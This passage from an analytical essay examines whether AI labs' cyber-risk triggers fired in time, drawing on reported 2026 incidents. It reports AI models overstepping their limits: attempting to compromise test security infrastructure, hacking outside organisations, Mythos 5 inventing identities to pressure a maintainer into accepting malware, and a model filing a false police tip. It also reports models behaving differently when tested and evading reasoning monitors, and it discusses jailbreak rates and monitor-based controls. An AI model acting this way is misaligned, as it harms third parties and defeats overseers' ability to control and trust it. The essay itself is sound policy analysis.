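OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that capability is a poor guide to this particular danger. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident and tested whether models would try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did, so a trigger based on hacking ability would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

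Astra's zero may make the model look better behaved than it is. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. The improvement also didn't carry over reliably to the next version. Associated Press reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns that included unauthorised behaviour.

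Anthropic's incidents provide less evidence about timing. Young (2026), in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*, reports that three of the company's models hacked outside organisations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", identifies them as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest test to April.

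Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no cyber threshold that these models could reach, so it had no trigger that could fire late. Anterola and colleagues explain that version 2.2 left the cyber threshold and its safeguards undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Adopting OpenAI's High threshold wouldn't have closed the gap, because High had the same weakness during testing.

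Some tests are also outside the developer's control. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. According to the Associated Press, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic said it was very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after it was told that real people were involved. A developer's trigger applies only to the developer, but the developer can require outside testers to adopt similar controls as a condition of access.

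CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported in August that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report, from the same week, that Meta's AI had hacked another company.

Almost no cyber trigger would have fired in two smaller cases on the Associated Press timeline. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police site, which required no hacking skill.

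In the other case, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The evaluation group Transluce described the attempts as rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful. It thought they resembled activity by OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently attribute them. Somebody watching those agents might have been warned weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government only in late September.

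### Mythos Preview's restricted release

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, two months after dropping cyber from its main policy. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company had reported that the model, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If the model could also turn enough of those flaws into working exploits, it would have been close to meeting the zero-day clause of OpenAI's Critical level almost five months before Astra received that rating.

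This is good evidence that a company can act in time without a formal trigger. Anthropic did have cyber tiers in the separate framework it wrote for California's law, so it was not entirely without a cyber trigger. It is unclear whether those tiers influenced the decision.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, and no written capability level required it to restrict later models. It could have released an equally capable successor without breaking any promise. The restriction also didn't cover the company's own tests, which had begun to cause intrusions around the time of the release, according to the dates Anadolu reported.

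Woodward and Rogoyski say the ability to find such flaws also reportedly prompted the US government's licensing order in June. That order didn't depend on any company's trigger, and the developer and the government hadn't agreed on a level at which restrictions should begin.

### What changed after Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. The company said the model's safeguards had to deal with attackers who used it and with unauthorised actions by the model itself.

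OpenAI trained Astra to refuse attackers' disguised requests more often. Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to add approved defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

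Refusals alone would still be a weak barrier to an attacker who kept trying. If each of ten jailbreaks had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). With Sol, the figure would be over 99%. Real jailbreaks aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers and later detection of abuse. But the weakness of refusals alone helps explain why OpenAI also limited who could use the most advanced capabilities.

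To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It warned customers that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. The company expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. A lower trigger would have imposed some of that friction earlier and on more models.

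An outside evaluation gives some reason to think Critical was not late for attacks on the best-defended systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on every challenge in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for Sol. It scored 52% in evading detection, close to Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

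OpenAI's experts, by contrast, had seen Astra break through a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Based on Irregular's results, a trigger with only OpenAI's end-to-end clause might well not have fired in September, and OpenAI would then have had to delay the new restrictions or impose them on its own judgement.

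On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Those fixes are a benefit of giving defenders access that the public doesn't have.

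OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came less than two weeks later. As thezvi quotes it, both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that Sol costs developers a quarter as much as Astra and that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use both models from launch. Only one model, which was restricted, had been rated Critical 11 weeks earlier, and the rating now covered a product for everyday work.

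OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. Infobae also reports that no model solved any of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges or successfully attacked a fully protected target.

OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so its ratings can't reflect further progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating, but the typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. For the same money, an attacker could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

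Safeguards can also weaken while the rating stays the same. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Both new models also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, and OpenAI changed their refusal boundaries in response. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are a large part of OpenAI's protection against unauthorised actions. If later models can evade them, a trigger that fires on time could still fail to prevent an incident.

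### Deliberate misuse

Attackers used AI against real organisations before OpenAI first treated a model as High, in February 2026. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, and a criminal with limited skills used AI to extort 17 organisations that same year.

It is doubtful that the safeguards tied to High would have stopped the espionage, even though the order of events looks bad for the triggers. The group told Anthropic's model that it was doing defensive testing. OpenAI's plans for High relied heavily on monitoring and on refusing clear requests for abuse, and a request disguised as a security test isn't clear abuse. Monitoring might have ended the campaign sooner. Vetting customers would have hindered the group more, though a state-backed group might have forged credentials or switched to another model. So an equivalent trigger at Anthropic in early 2025 would probably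 have reduced the harm without preventing the campaign.

The attacks on governments in autumn 2026 are even harder to connect to a trigger. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. In Britain, an AI-enabled attack forced some welfare and pensions services offline. The European Commission had been dealing with another since 22 October. Canada didn't identify its attackers or link the three cases.

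According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), European security staff reportedly detected ARTEX in the attack on the Commission. ARTEX is open-source software that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has linked its use to hackers associated with China and North Korea.

Which trigger could have helped depends on the model behind ARTEX, which the reports don't name. If the attackers used a hosted model, its developer might have detected the abuse and closed their accounts. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, only a decision not to publish that model would have kept it from them. The second possibility is realistic because, by October, attackers could have downloaded models that performed fairly well on cyber ranges.

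Canadian officials said that many of the techniques and flaws were already well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. Such attacks don't require the unknown flaws or novel strategies that OpenAI's Critical level describes, so a model could be useful in them long before it reached Critical. This supports the claim that models give attackers useful help early, but it doesn't show that any one company's safeguards would have prevented these attacks.

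An AI startup called Cathedral provided a more controlled example in October. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers spent a few days trying and failing to enter Anthropic's systems under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and that its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through other companies' business software. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that the agents reached limited sales, personnel and IT systems but not its source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules.

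So even a well-funded AI company can have entry points that agents find faster than people do. This is only one case, though, and Cathedral may have learned from the human attempts where the agents should look.

Most of these incidents did far less damage than the frameworks are meant to prevent, which is a fair defense of the existing triggers in most of the misuse cases. An incident that forces a government to shut down a permit system for a few days doesn't show that a trigger for billion-dollar attacks is late. The low damage in the testing incidents is less reassuring. Those models were pursuing goals set by a test, not trying to cause losses, so the damage they did is weak evidence of how much they could have done.

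The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October may be an exception. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the thieves took more than $6.3 billion. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The remaining $3.45 billion or so is more than three times California's $1 billion threshold, if stolen assets count as damage, but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

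AI played some part in the break-in, but perhaps a small one. The thieves posed as executives in a fake recruitment process, infected an employee's computer and then used Binance's internal AI tool to reach other engineers' machines. The campaign lasted months, and people clearly directed it. Binance's account doesn't show that the thieves needed the tool to succeed, or that a developer's safeguards would have detected intruders using an employee's access.

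*Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025 by tricking its chief executive into approving a transaction. The FBI has linked the Binance theft to North Korea as well, which North Korea disputes. If North Korea was responsible for both, it had already stolen more than $1 billion before any model in the table existed. The Binance theft was about four times as large, but the size of a theft also depends on how much money the victim holds.

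On present evidence, the Binance theft shows a problem with California's cyberattack clause rather than a trigger that fired late. A human team could use a model for one necessary step, steal $6.3 billion, and still fall outside the clause.
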